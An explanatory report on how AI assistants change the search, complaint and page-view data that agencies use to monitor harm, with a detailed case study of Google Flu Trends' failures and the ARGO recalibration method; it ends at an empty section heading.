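# How AI assistants distort the behavioural data used to monitor harm

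## Behavioural signals and how they are used to monitor harm

Regulators, health agencies and technology companies usually infer harm from behavioural signals rather than observing it as it happens. These signals are records of things people did, such as searching for a symptom, complaining about a bank or reporting a scam. The records are cheap to collect and arrive quickly, and institutions have built large monitoring systems on them. All these systems assume that a person who suffers a given harm this year will search, write and complain in much the same way as a person who suffered it last year.

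AI assistants make that assumption less reliable. An AI assistant is a system built on a large language model (software trained on large amounts of text to produce text) that writes, searches or acts for a user. An assistant that carries out steps by itself, such as filling in and submitting a form, is called an agent. When people use an assistant for some of their searches and complaints, the same amount of harm can leave more records, fewer records, or records that look different.

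### From a harmful event to a decision

A person who suffers a harmful event may not notice it for months, or ever. Those who do notice may search for information, write to someone, file a report or do nothing. If they search or file a report, some organisation stores a record of it, and staff or software count the records and sort them into categories. An overseer, meaning anyone with the power to intervene, then looks at the counts and decides whether to act. Events drop out at every step, so the counts include only some of them.

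A woman who finds a debt she does not recognise on her credit report can complain to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for consumer finance. According to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026), the bureau sent about 90% of the complaints it received in 2025 to the companies concerned, referred 3% to other agencies and found 7% not actionable. A company normally has 15 days to answer. The bureau's analysts also read the complaint texts for common problems. The CFPB uses the data to spot risks to consumers, report to Congress, and support supervision and enforcement, according to its *Consumer Response Intake Form* filing. The woman's complaint may therefore get her credit file corrected, and may also contribute to an investigation if many people report the same problem.

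Public health agencies use a similar chain for early warning. In England, a parent whose toddler keeps vomiting may ring NHS 111, the health service's advice line, or complete its online symptom assessment. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) analyses anonymised daily counts of these contacts by symptom. UKHSA's *Remote Health Advice Syndromic Surveillance System Bulletin (England) 2025 Week 40* (2025) noted a small increase in calls about vomiting, particularly for children aged 1 to 4. The method is fast because the agency can see such a rise without waiting for laboratory tests.

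An AI company's safety team can start looking for harm in its usage logs, the stored conversations between users and the company's assistant. Suppose a user asks the assistant to write a series of messages pressing an elderly relative to transfer money. An automatic classifier flags the conversation, a reviewer reads it, and the team suspends the account or changes how the assistant responds to such requests. The victim has not reported anything and may not yet know that anything is wrong.

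### The reporting identity

A simple piece of bookkeeping connects the records to the harm:

**reports = reporting rate × real events + spurious reports**

The reporting rate is the share of real harmful events that produce a report in a given channel. A spurious report is one with no real harmful event behind it, whether the sender was mistaken, sent a duplicate or was committing fraud. The overseer observes the number of reports but usually doesn't know the number of real harmful events, the reporting rate or the number of spurious reports.

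Reporting rates can be very low, and they differ by channel. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), a survey of 5,173 US adults, found that 79% of scam victims in 2025 told at least one organisation, most often a bank. Only 13% told federal law enforcement or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which collects fraud reports nationwide. In a report on fraud against older adults, the FTC (2025) cites a 2021 study by K. B. Anderson, which found that 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private complaints organisation. This figure is not directly comparable with Gallup's 13%, because Gallup asked about each household's costliest scam of the year, and people probably report large losses more readily than small ones.

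Two invented cases, both starting from a reporting rate of 5%, show how the identity behaves.

| | Real events | Reporting rate | Real reports | Spurious reports | Total reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10,000 | 5% | 500 | 100 | 600 |
| (a) Harm constant, reporting easier | 10,000 | 12% | 1,200 | 800 | 2,000 |
| (b) Harm doubles, reporting rate halves | 20,000 | 2.5% | 500 | 100 | 600 |

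In case (a), reports more than triple while harm does not change. An analyst who still assumed the old reporting rate and the old number of spurious reports would subtract 100 from 2,000, divide by 0.05 and conclude that 38,000 events had occurred, nearly four times the true number. The increase also helps the overseer, who now learns of about 1,200 real events instead of 500. Some of the extra 700 reports may come from people who could not have written a complaint before. But the spurious share has risen from about 17% of all reports to 40%, so each report deserves less trust.

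Case (b) is more dangerous because nobody opens an inquiry when the total stays flat. Harm has doubled, but the total has not changed, so the same analyst would still calculate 10,000 events.

### Wrong levels and wrong trends

An estimate of harm can be wrong about the level, meaning how much harm there is, or the trend, meaning whether it is growing or shrinking. Overseers are used to working with wrong levels. In fraud, for example, people aged 60 and over reported losing nearly $2.4 billion in 2024, but the FTC estimates that they actually lost between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion, depending on assumptions about under-reporting. This eightfold range leaves the level close to unknown. There is no official count of victims either. In April 2025, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, recommended that the CFPB, the FBI and the FTC produce a single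 government-wide estimate of the number of people affected by scams. The FBI and the FTC objected that their mandates differ, but GAO maintains its recommendation.

The trend can still be accurate despite these errors. If the reporting rate is 5% every year and spurious reports are few, a doubling of harm doubles the reports. The overseer can see the doubling without knowing the 5%, because a constant error cancels when one year's count is divided by another's. Most monitoring therefore depends on the trend, and some agencies' guidance limits the data to comparisons over time. UKHSA's *Syndromic surveillance* page says that readers may use its data to follow trends and to compare current activity with historical baselines, but not to estimate the total number of cases or to compare levels between areas.

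An error that changes over time does not cancel out. Leaving spurious reports aside, growth in reports equals growth in the reporting rate multiplied by growth in events, which is 2.4 × 1 in case (a) and 0.5 × 2 in case (b). Ordinary technical faults can also distort a trend. In the same October 2025 bulletin, UKHSA warned of a possible coding fault in online assessments in South East England, which had affected the national trend for several symptoms, especially among adults aged 45 and over.

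A gradual change in the reporting rate distorts comparisons over long periods more than over short ones. If the rate climbed smoothly from 5% to 12% over two years, it would add less than 1% a week to the number of reports. UKHSA's *National flu and COVID-19 surveillance report* (2025) recorded a one-week rise in family-doctor consultations for flu-like illness from 18.3 to 23.6 per 100,000 registered patients, or 29%, and a drift of under 1% would hardly matter next to that. But the same drift would add about 55% a year to the annual totals a regulator might compare. A sudden change could distort even a weekly series, for example if a popular assistant gained a complaint-filing feature overnight.

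### Nowcasting, distribution shift and ground truth

Official figures come late, so agencies also practise nowcasting, which means estimating the present level of something, such as flu, from faster data. One version works from incomplete reports. The latest counts are always too low because some recent cases have not yet been reported. Johnson, Tang and colleagues (2026) set out to correct this bias in *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data*. New York City's health department has used such a method for COVID-19 and mpox. *Nowcasting to Monitor Real-Time Mpox Trends During the 2022 Outbreak* explains that the method uses the event and report dates of each case to work out how long reports have usually taken, then projects how many recent cases have yet to be reported.

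Suppose that 60% of cases normally reach the department within three days. If 30 cases from Monday have arrived by Thursday, the nowcast for Monday is 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50. Now suppose that people start to report faster, so that 90% of cases arrive within three days. Monday's 50 cases produce 45 reports by Thursday, and the old formula gives 45 ÷ 0.6 = 75. The outbreak seems to have grown by half, although the number of cases is the same. *An application of nowcasting methods*, which tested several approaches on norovirus cases in England, found that performance can be sensitive to how consistently cases are reported.

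This problem is an example of distribution shift, a change in the data that makes a model fitted to earlier data unreliable. Other nowcasts, which use a separate signal such as web searches, can fail in the same way. A famous example is Google Flu Trends, a search-based flu estimator that Google withdrew after large errors. Monitoring can also cause a shift because people respond to being measured, an effect called performativity.

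To detect a shift, an overseer needs ground truth, meaning a trusted finding about what happened that can be used to check the behavioural signal. For flu, laboratory tests come close. In the week when consultations for flu-like illness rose by 29%, the share of family doctors' swabs that tested positive for influenza also rose, from 29.1% to 36.0%. This is good evidence that the rise in consultations was not due only to a change in patients' habits. UKHSA still urges caution, because changes in who gets tested can also change the share of positive tests.

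No test can confirm a complaint the way a swab can confirm an infection. In 2025 companies returned about 469,800 complaints to the CFPB on suspicion of fraud, and one credit reporting agency made more than 90% of those returns. Some of the suspicions are surely right, but they come from the companies being complained about, so they are weak evidence of whether a complaint is fraudulent.

### Where an assistant enters the chain

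People may ask an assistant a question they would otherwise have typed into a search engine. Someone who receives an odd text message from a "bank", for example, may paste it into a chatbot, so the search engine logs no query. This lowers the reporting rate for any monitor that relies on search data. Complaints could fall or rise, because a good answer may settle the problem or tell a victim where to complain. Gallup lists not knowing where to report as one reason scams go unrecorded. The change in habits is recent, but health researchers have noticed it. McClymont, Lambert and colleagues (2024), in *Internet-based Surveillance Systems and Infectious Diseases Prediction*, reviewed 39 studies that tracked influenza, dengue or COVID-19 through searches, social media and similar data. They described chatbots as an alternative to searching for one's symptoms, and knew of no published study that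 used chatbot data for surveillance.

People can also submit reports as AI-assisted text, meaning text that a language model wrote or substantially edited for them. This changes the content of the reports and may change the category that a classifier or staff member assigns to them. The total number of reports can therefore stay accurate while the counts for each category become wrong.

Filing a complaint takes time, some skill with official language and some confidence, and an assistant reduces the need for all three. This raises the reporting rate, but it also makes spurious reports easier to file. Case (a) results from the two effects together.

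Finally, an agent can file a complaint by itself. An agent with access to a bank account might find a duplicate charge that its user never noticed and report it without the user deciding to complain. Reports that people file on a victim's behalf suggest that the identity of the filer matters. The FTC found that relatives, carers or other third parties submitted about 16% of the 2024 fraud reports made for people aged 80 and over. The median loss in those third-party reports was $6,000, against $1,650 for the age group as a whole. Perhaps relatives step in when the loss is large, or perhaps large losses are the ones they find out about. Either way, a change in who files would change the typical reported loss even if fraud itself stayed the same.

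### How many people use assistants

This matters because so many people use assistants. CTV News reported that ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026, and by December OpenAI put the figure at 1.2 billion. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) points out that people with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once, so the actual number of people is probably lower.

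Surveys avoid the double counting. According to *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* (Southern, 2026), 49% of US adults use AI chatbots and 60% read AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that Google places above its search results. A larger share, 77%, encounter such summaries at least sometimes, according to *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026).

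KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) found that 32% of US adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year, the same share as had used social media for it. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reports that some users want to diagnose themselves or understand a laboratory result. People have long typed such questions into search engines.

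Adoption is also uneven and still changing. KFF found that some people, particularly younger adults, turned to chatbots partly because they had trouble affording or reaching health care. But NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports that the largest recent increases in use were among first-time users and adults aged 45 and older. If those older adults now search less, a search-based monitor would show their health improving relative to everyone else's.

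## Google Flu Trends and the failure of search-based nowcasting

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes a weekly figure for flu-like illness, with a delay of one to two weeks. It is the percentage of visits to a network of doctors and clinics in which the patient has a fever with a cough or sore throat. In November 2008 Google launched Google Flu Trends, which estimated the same percentage from web searches with a delay of about a day. The service missed the first wave of the 2009 flu pandemic, estimated more than twice the CDC's figure in January 2013, and closed in 2015. AI assistants played no part in these errors, but researchers know an unusual amount about how this behavioural signal failed because they could check years of estimates against the CDC's data.

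### From searches to doctor visits

*Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2009) describes the method. The team, from Google and the CDC, took the 50 million most common search queries in the United States. For each query, they counted how many times people in a region typed exactly those words in a given week, then divided by all searches there that week to remove the effect of general growth in searching. They called the result a query fraction.

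Software then tested each query separately. In each of nine regions, it fitted a model that used the query to predict the CDC's percentage over 128 weeks, and checked the predictions on weeks left out of the fit. It tested 450 million models in total. The team ranked the queries by how well they matched the CDC's data across all nine regions, then added together increasing numbers of the top queries and got the best fit with 45. Most of these concerned flu symptoms, remedies and complications such as pneumonia, although nobody had picked them for their meaning.

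The final model had one input:

**logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(Q) + ε**

P is the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, Q is the 45 queries' share of all searches, and ε is the error. The logit of P is the natural logarithm of P/(1 − P), which keeps every estimate of P between 0 and 100%. The team estimated β₀ and β₁ from 1,152 data points (128 weeks in nine regions) and used the same values for every region and every later week.

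Those fixed numbers have the same role as a fixed reporting rate. Suppose that β₁ is 1 and the model's estimate is 4%. If the flu-related share of searches then rises by half for some reason other than illness, the estimate rises to about 5.9%, just as it would if illness had caused the increase.

On 42 weeks of fresh data from 2007–08, the estimates had a mean correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures. Ginsberg and colleagues nonetheless wrote that the system should not replace traditional surveillance, and that panic among healthy people or the recall of a popular flu remedy could cause a false alarm.

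### The missed wave of 2009

The first serious error was an underestimate. A new strain of H1N1 influenza reached the United States in the spring of 2009, outside the normal flu season, and Google's estimates hardly rose. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) found that the model's total for flu-like illness above the normal baseline was about 3% of what the CDC's network recorded. Flu-like illness peaked at 14.3% of emergency department visits in New York City, while the model's highest estimate for New York State was 1.4%.

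In *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), Google staff and a CDC co-author looked for the reason. Searches about complications of flu, including the common misspelling "pnumonia", made up 42% of the volume in the original model. People made fewer of these searches during the pandemic than the level of illness would have predicted. Searches for "symptoms of flu" continued to track the CDC's data closely, but queries containing the word "flu" made up only 2% of the model's volume. The model excluded "swine flu", a popular search, because it had no record of tracking flu in earlier seasons.

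In September 2009 Google replaced the model with one that used about 160 queries, with queries about symptoms making up most of their combined search volume. For the first wave, the old model's correlation with the CDC's data was 0.29 and the new model's was 0.95. This comparison favours the new model because Google had fitted it to data from that wave.

Correlation is also a poor test here, because a series can rise and fall in step with the true figures while staying far below them. Olson and colleagues, who counted slightly different weeks, found a high correlation for the old model in the same wave (an R² of 0.91), even though it had missed nearly all of the illness. Its estimates followed the trend but were too low to alert a health official watching for a pandemic.

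### The overestimates of 2011 to 2013

*Google Disease Trends*, the company's own account of the error by Copeland, Romano and colleagues, gives a CDC figure of 4.52% and a Google estimate of 10.56% for the week of 13 January 2013. Nature's *When Google got flu wrong* (2013) described Google's estimate of the Christmas peak as almost double the CDC's. The two comparisons are compatible because the CDC's figure peaked at about 6% in late December and then fell, while Google's estimate kept climbing for another three weeks.

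The bad winter drew attention to an older problem. *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues) reports that the estimate was too high in 100 of the 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013. In the first week of 2012 it was about 65% above the CDC's figure, but there was so little flu that winter that the gap was roughly one percentage point and few people noticed.

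### What went wrong

With 50 million candidate queries and only 128 weeks of data, some queries will match the flu season by chance. Of the queries ranked 46th to 100th in the original search, 19 were unrelated to flu, with topics including "high school basketball". The cut-off at 45 happened to exclude them. *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (Yang, Santillana and Kou, 2015) repeated the exercise with a public Google tool that finds searches matching a given data series. With CDC data up to March 2009, the tool returned terms such as "march vacation" and "basketball standings". When the data also included the pandemic year, which had an out-of-season wave, most of the terms were about flu.

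The selection method demonstrably failed to separate searches about flu from others that rise in winter. It is less certain that this explains the miss of 2009, because pneumonia and bronchitis are complications of flu, whereas basketball only coincides with flu season. Cook and colleagues suggest that people may search differently when they fall ill in summer, but say the exact cause is hard to determine.

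**Searches prompted by news.** Google said its model overestimated flu in 2012–13 because heavy press coverage of a severe season led worried but healthy people to search. The company had known since 2008 that publicity could increase searches for a term. When the *New York Times* printed one of the model's search terms in its launch story, searches for it rose at once. Google had software to remove such spikes, which usually last three to seven days, but it was not built for a surge that lasted a whole season.

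Copeland and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis, and Lazer and colleagues call the evidence for it tenuous. Lazer and colleagues object that the bird flu scare of 2005–06 and the swine flu scare of 2009 did not produce comparable overestimates, and that the errors of 2011–12 began before the coverage. The first objection is weaker than the second, because Google had fitted its 2009 model to data from both scares, and the selection process would tend to reject any query that had jumped during them without a matching rise in illness. The lack of comparable overestimates in those periods is therefore weak evidence of how the model would handle a new scare.

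Changes to Google's own search engine may have contributed to the errors in Google Flu Trends. In June 2011 Google announced that it had started to suggest additional searches to users, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" or "cough". Someone who typed "cough" might now see the word "flu", click on it and go on to look up treatments. This would raise the flu-related share of searches even if no more people were ill. The timing fits the run of overestimates that began in 2011, and searches for flu treatments and for how to tell flu from a cold moved closely with the errors.

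Lazer and colleagues infer that such changes were probably at least part of the cause. An experiment comparing users who saw the new suggestions with users who did not could settle the question, but outsiders could not run one, and Google had not published the list of search terms.

**Deliberate manipulation.** Lazer's group distinguishes "blue team" from "red team" dynamics. The blue team is the company that runs the platform, which changes its product for commercial reasons and alters the data as a side effect. The red team is users who change their behaviour in order to move the measurement, as political campaigns have done to make a candidate trend on Twitter. The two call for different defences, because a company can log its product changes and share the log with whoever uses the data, whereas manipulators hide what they do and have more reason to do it as more people rely on the signal.

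Nobody has found evidence that users manipulated Google Flu Trends. Google kept the search terms it used secret, partly because publishing them would have distorted the searches. Olson and colleagues say that this secrecy made the reasons for the errors difficult to identify.

The best-demonstrated cause is that Google did not keep its model up to date. In 2011, Cook and colleagues had promised annual updates, but the company kept the 2009 version because it seemed to be working. After the bad winter, Copeland and colleagues refitted the same model to data from 2003 to 2012. The estimate for the worst week fell from 10.56% to 8.21%, which removes about two-fifths of the error. A different statistical method, which gave each query its own weight, brought the estimate down to 5.82%. The remaining error of 1.3 points could come from news, product changes or both.

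Google introduced a corrected model in the autumn of 2013. In its first season, the estimates were too high in 23 of 31 weeks, and the estimated peak was about 30% above the CDC's. Lazer and colleagues could not tell whether the new model captured the link between searches and illness any better or just produced lower estimates than the old one.

### ARGO and the value of late data

The CDC's figures were late, but they kept coming, and Google's model ignored them between updates. Yang and colleagues built their alternative, ARGO (short for "autoregression with Google search data"), around those figures. Each week it works as follows:

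1. Take the CDC's figures for the previous 52 weeks and the current frequency of 100 search terms.
2. Fit a model to the most recent 104 weeks, giving a separate weight to each past figure and each search term.
3. Use the weights to estimate the current week.
4. When the next CDC figure arrives, move the 104-week window forward and fit the model again.

The equation is:

**yₜ = μ + Σ αⱼ yₜ₋ⱼ + Σ βᵢ Xᵢ,ₜ + εₜ**

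Here yₜ is the logit of the CDC's percentage in week t, the first sum runs over the 52 previous weeks, and the second runs over the 100 search terms, with Xᵢ,ₜ the logarithm of term i's frequency. The model estimates 153 numbers from only 104 weeks of data, which would normally make the fit meaningless. Yang and colleagues therefore add a penalty on the size of the weights that sets most of them to zero. In an average week, only 14 of the 100 search terms have a nonzero weight. The penalty also removes terms that stop tracking flu, even if nobody knows why they stopped.

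Yang and colleagues compared several methods by their root mean square error, a measure of typical error that gives large misses extra weight. They divided each method's error by the error from repeating the CDC's figure from the week before, so a result above 1 means the method was less accurate than reusing the previous week's figure.

| Period | Google Flu Trends | Last three CDC figures only | ARGO |
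|---|---|---|---|
| March 2009 – July 2015 | 2.216 | 0.957 | 0.608 |
| 2009 pandemic | 0.773 | 0.813 | 0.640 |
| 2011–12 season | 3.023 | 1.051 | 0.807 |
| 2012–13 season | 4.451 | 1.191 | 0.687 |
| 2013–14 season | 0.986 | 0.969 | 0.306 |
| 2014–15 season | 0.700 | 0.928 | 0.438 |

Over the whole period, Google's estimates had more than twice the error of copying last week's number, while ARGO's had about 40% less error than copying. ARGO's estimates are reconstructions made after the failures were known, although for each week the model received only searches up to that week and CDC figures up to the week before. Searches do seem to add information that official data lack. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* found that adding Google's estimates to a continually refitted model cut its average error by 16.0% to 52.7%, depending on the length of the fitting period.

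ARGO still makes mistakes, but it recovers from them. Its estimate at the start of the 2009 pandemic was too low because flu activity in the official data was usually low in spring. The following week's refit gave more weight to searches and less to past figures. The surge in searches in 2012–13 also distorted ARGO's estimates, but it placed the peak one week late, compared with about four weeks late for Google Flu Trends.

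These recoveries depend entirely on the official series. Suppose a redesign of the search page doubles flu searches overnight. ARGO's next estimate will be too high, and the model can correct its weights only by comparing that estimate with the CDC's figure. If the CDC stopped publishing, the weights would stay fixed and ARGO would be exposed to the same drift as other fixed models. The official series also has to be independent of whatever disturbed the searches. The CDC's data on flu-like illness do not fully meet this condition, because a scare can send more people to the doctor as well as to Google. Nor do the data necessarily track actual influenza infections, as *Monitoring Influenza Activity in the United States* (Ortiz, Zhou and colleagues, 2011) notes.

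Most of the harms that regulators watch have no equivalent of the CDC's weekly flu figures. Without an official count of scam victims, a search-based scam monitor could not be recalibrated unless someone created a benchmark, for example by investigating a random sample of cases.

### Whether the repair lasted

*Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (Kandula and Shaman, 2019) argues that critics judged the service against goals it was never meant to meet. Google designed it to supplement official data, and the CDC's own first figures are provisional and change as late reports arrive. The paper combines Google's estimates with the three latest CDC figures in a standard statistical model, which cut the mean squared error by 44% over four ordinary seasons and by 89% in the bad season of 2012–13. Even so, an estimate from official data alone had a smaller error in 2012–13 than the one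 that included searches (0.431 against 0.617).

The flu seasons of 2017–18 and 2018–19 were a better test because they brought large, long and unusual outbreaks, the conditions in which Google Flu Trends had failed. Kandula and Shaman report that their search-based nowcasts made no large errors in either season. This supports recalibration for flu in a country with a good weekly series, but it does not show whether recalibration would work for places or harms without one.

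Recalibration also corrects for slower changes in search habits. *Associations Between Online Search Trends and Outpatient Visits for Common Medical Symptoms* (Heumann and Steinhubl, 2025) found that US searches for "cough" rose by 208% between 2004 and 2019, while visits to doctors and hospitals for coughs fell by 41.5%. Searches per visit therefore rose more than fivefold, or about 12% a year. People may have found reassurance online or been unable to afford a doctor; the statistical tests were mixed. A model fitted in 2004 and never updated would have greatly overestimated visits by 2019, but refitting it on a rolling two-year window would have corrected most of the error.

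A harder case, which Yang and colleagues list among ARGO's limitations, is an abrupt change in how a search engine works or displays health information. They expected the model to correct itself quickly. But if people take their symptoms to a chatbot and the searches disappear, refitting the model can only lower the weight on searches until the estimate relies on old official figures. That would prevent another error like the one in 2013, but the nowcast would be only about as good as the middle column of the table, which over six years was barely better than repeating last week's number.

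## What query logs miss when people ask an AI assistant

A query log is a search engine's record of what people typed and when. People now ask AI chatbots some questions instead, so those questions never reach the log, and the people who still search are no longer typical of the population. AI assistants also run searches of their own, which a log may record as if a person had typed them. AI summaries answer questions on the results page, so people click on fewer links. Researchers have measured the lost clicks well but have almost no measurements of the assistants' own searches.

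### Questions that move to chatbots

OpenAI says ChatGPT receives about a fifth as many search-like questions as Google receives searches, although Southern (2026), in *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says*, notes that traffic data don't match this estimate. OpenAI counts only the questions for which ChatGPT searches the web, so it omits those the model answers from its training, which could include many ordinary questions about symptoms. It is also unclear how many of the counted questions would otherwise have gone to Google, since people also ask chatbots things they would never have typed into a search engine.

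Better evidence comes from following the same households over time. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) uses desktop browsing records from a US panel between October 2024 and July 2025. It compares 1,008 households that had started to use ChatGPT regularly, meaning in at least three consecutive weeks, with households that would start later. The new users searched more at first, making about 9 extra searches a week on a base of 35. By weeks 20 to 30 they were making about 14 fewer, a drop of 39%. Part of the drop may have had another cause. For example, a household might start using ChatGPT because someone has begun looking for a job, and its searches would then rise for a while and fall again even without ChatGPT.

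OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without an account on 5 February 2025, which allowed a cleaner test because the timing did not depend on the households' behaviour. Shi and colleagues compared 945 households that already used ChatGPT without an account with 429 that had used Google's Gemini but never ChatGPT. They detected no overall change in searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a rise or fall of nearly four searches a week. Among households that had searched less than the median, searches fell by 3.7 a week, or 36%.

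The true effect could easily be smaller than 36%. ChatGPT use in those households rose by only about one session every nine weeks, and one session could hardly replace 33 searches, though web search may also have made their existing sessions more useful. Together, the two tests make it likely that regular ChatGPT users end up searching less, but the size of the drop is uncertain and the tests do not cover phones.

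Earlier studies disagree about whether people search more or less after adopting a chatbot. *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior* (Padilla, Lam and colleagues, 2025) found a slow decline in searching among people who took up chatbots in 2022 and 2023. The decline began around the 20th week and reached 21.7%, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*. But *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) found a short-lived rise. Shi and colleagues' data contain both patterns at different times after adoption, which may explain the disagreement. A wave of new users could therefore raise a search-based estimate for a month and then lower it.

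The type of search that disappears matters as much as the number. In Padilla and colleagues' data, searches with question words such as "how" and "why" fell sharply, while searches for the name of a website held steady. Google Trends, the public tool for comparing the popularity of search terms, relies on relative search volumes, as Google Flu Trends did. Relative volumes would not change if every type of search fell by 39%. But suppose flu accounts for 1% of searches. If flu searches fell by 40% and all others by 10%, flu's share would drop to 0.67%, and the illness would seem to have declined by a third.

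A researcher might not be able to explain such a drop. Google changed how it collects Google Trends data in 2016, 2017 and 2022 without clearly documenting the changes (Springer, Strzelecki and colleagues, 2025, *Setting trends with google*). A sudden shift in the data could come from the tool or from how people search. The data are noisiest for terms with few searches, according to the same paper, so the data for a term could also become less reliable as people stop typing it.

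The browsing studies do not report health questions separately, so the evidence on those comes mainly from surveys. In the KFF poll on chatbots and health, 68% of US adults had used a search engine to look for health information in the past year, more than twice the share that had used AI. In June 2026, however, KFF reported that 29% of adults used AI for health information at least monthly, up from about 17% two years earlier.

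Many people who ask a chatbot about their health also use a search engine. Wardle, Urbani and Wang's *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews* cites a survey of 2,002 US adults in which 62% of those who took health questions to a chatbot still typically relied on a search engine first, and only 14% started with the chatbot. Wardle and colleagues also watched 27 people look up health questions in 2024. Participants moved back and forth between Google and ChatGPT, and some valued ChatGPT for suggesting keywords. Someone who would once have typed "cough won't go away" into Google might therefore ask a chatbot and then search Google for "bronchitis", which a model with a fixed list of phrases could miss.

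Programmers were early to move their questions to AI assistants, and they had been asking them in public. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) cites two 2024 studies that found less activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, after ChatGPT launched. One of them, by Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, estimated that posting fell by about 25% within six months, relative to similar sites in Russia and China, where fewer people could use ChatGPT. The decline has continued, and in December 2025 users posted fewer than 5,000 questions, down from roughly 200,000 a month at the site's peak in the mid-2010s. ChatGPT cannot account for all of this, because the site had been shrinking for years before 2022. Still, a software company that watched Stack Overflow for early signs of a faulty update would now see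 few questions there, even if the fault was serious.

### The people who still search

Some groups move more of their questions to chatbots than others, so an agency cannot correct its estimates by multiplying them all by the same constant.

Suppose a model assumes 10 searches per case of an illness, which was correct before chatbots. Young people then move 60% of their questions to a chatbot, so they make only 4 searches per case, while old people still make 10. Each of the three outbreaks below has 1,000 cases.

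| Outbreak | Young cases | Old cases | Searches | Model's estimate | Estimate × 1.43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly split | 500 | 500 | 2,000 + 5,000 = 7,000 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Mostly young | 800 | 200 | 3,200 + 2,000 = 5,200 | 520 | 743 |
| Mostly old | 200 | 800 | 800 + 8,000 = 8,800 | 880 | 1,257 |

After the evenly split outbreak, the agency learns the true number of cases and calculates a correction factor of 1,000 ÷ 700, or about 1.43. If the next outbreak affects mostly young people, the corrected estimate is 743, which is a quarter too low. If it affects mostly old people, the estimate is a quarter too high. An agency that saw a mostly old outbreak followed by a mostly young one would conclude that cases had fallen by 41%, when they had not changed.

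The reason is that the number of searches per case depends on who is ill. If *y* is the young share of cases, it is

**searches per case = 10 × (1 − 0.6*y*)**

and the right correction factor is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.6*y*). Early in an outbreak the agency doesn't know *y*. Regular refitting, as in the ARGO flu model, would not solve this either, because the model would learn the average mix of patients over the past two years and apply it to the current week.

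Separate factors for each age group would work if the log recorded ages, because the agency could then divide young people's 3,200 searches by 4 to recover the 800 cases. But Google Trends does not break searches down by age, and the 60% would keep changing as more people took up chatbots.

Real differences between groups are less clear-cut than in the example. In KFF's polling, adults under 30 were more likely than older adults to use AI for health information. But a later KFF poll found that people aged 30 to 49 turned to AI more frequently, as did graduates and people with higher incomes, according to Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media*. In a survey of 2,406 Americans cited by Wardle and colleagues, people who used ChatGPT for health information were younger on average than those who did not (33 against 39), but less likely to have a degree. An agency would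 therefore not know whether to adjust its estimates up or down for education.

Comparisons between countries may also be distorted. *The slow death of search engines*, a blog post from June 2025, compared how often people in each country searched for "ChatGPT" and for "Google", and found the largest shifts towards ChatGPT in Latin America and South Asia. The measure is crude, since many people open ChatGPT without searching for it, but it suggests that a single worldwide correction would fail for the same reason as a single correction for all ages.

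### Searches and page views from machines

When someone asks an assistant about a rash, the assistant may run several web searches before it answers. If it uses its own index of the web, Google records none of them. If an agent opens a browser and types into Google's search box, Google may log five searches where a person would have made two. A shift from search engines to assistants could therefore lower or raise the number of logged searches. There seem to be no public figures on how many searches by assistants end up in search engines' logs, so the size of this error is unknown.

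Wikipedia shows the problem best, because the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs it, publishes its traffic data and tries to separate people from software. In 2014 David McIver and John Brownstein showed that views of Wikipedia's flu-related articles could be used to estimate flu levels in the United States. Petrillo and Müller report in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia* that bots account for 35% of page views. Bots also account for 65% of the traffic that is most expensive to serve, partly because they request obscure pages that the foundation's servers have not cached.

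Those shares depend on recognising the bots, and in 2025 the foundation discovered that it had missed many of them. Around May it noticed unusually high numbers of page views that appeared to be human, mostly from Brazil. It improved its bot detection, reclassified the traffic from March to August, and found that much of the surge in May and June came from bots built to evade detection. With the bot traffic removed, human page views were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024.

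The reclassification is good evidence that disguised bots can distort a public data series, because the foundation can inspect its own server records. The reason for the 8% decline is less certain. UCLA Anderson Review notes that the foundation blamed both generative AI and social media, and the total does not show how much each contributed. It is also unclear how many of the disguised bots were fetching pages for AI assistants rather than, for example, collecting training data. For someone tracking an illness through page views, the delay would have mattered more than the cause, because the foundation published its correction in October, far too late for a nowcast of May.

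Even a perfect bot filter would not remove page views from real people following an AI assistant's suggestion. When Pew Research Center (2026) analysed Wikipedia's page views, it excluded automated traffic and then dropped any page with a share of mobile views below 5% or above 95%, which is a sign of bots. It also had to remove the article on Cleopatra by hand, because Google's voice assistant had inflated the article's view count by offering Cleopatra as an example query. The extra readers were probably real people, so their behaviour would not have looked automated. If an assistant suggested "flu symptoms" in the same way, the data could falsely indicate an outbreak.

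### AI summaries and the missing clicks

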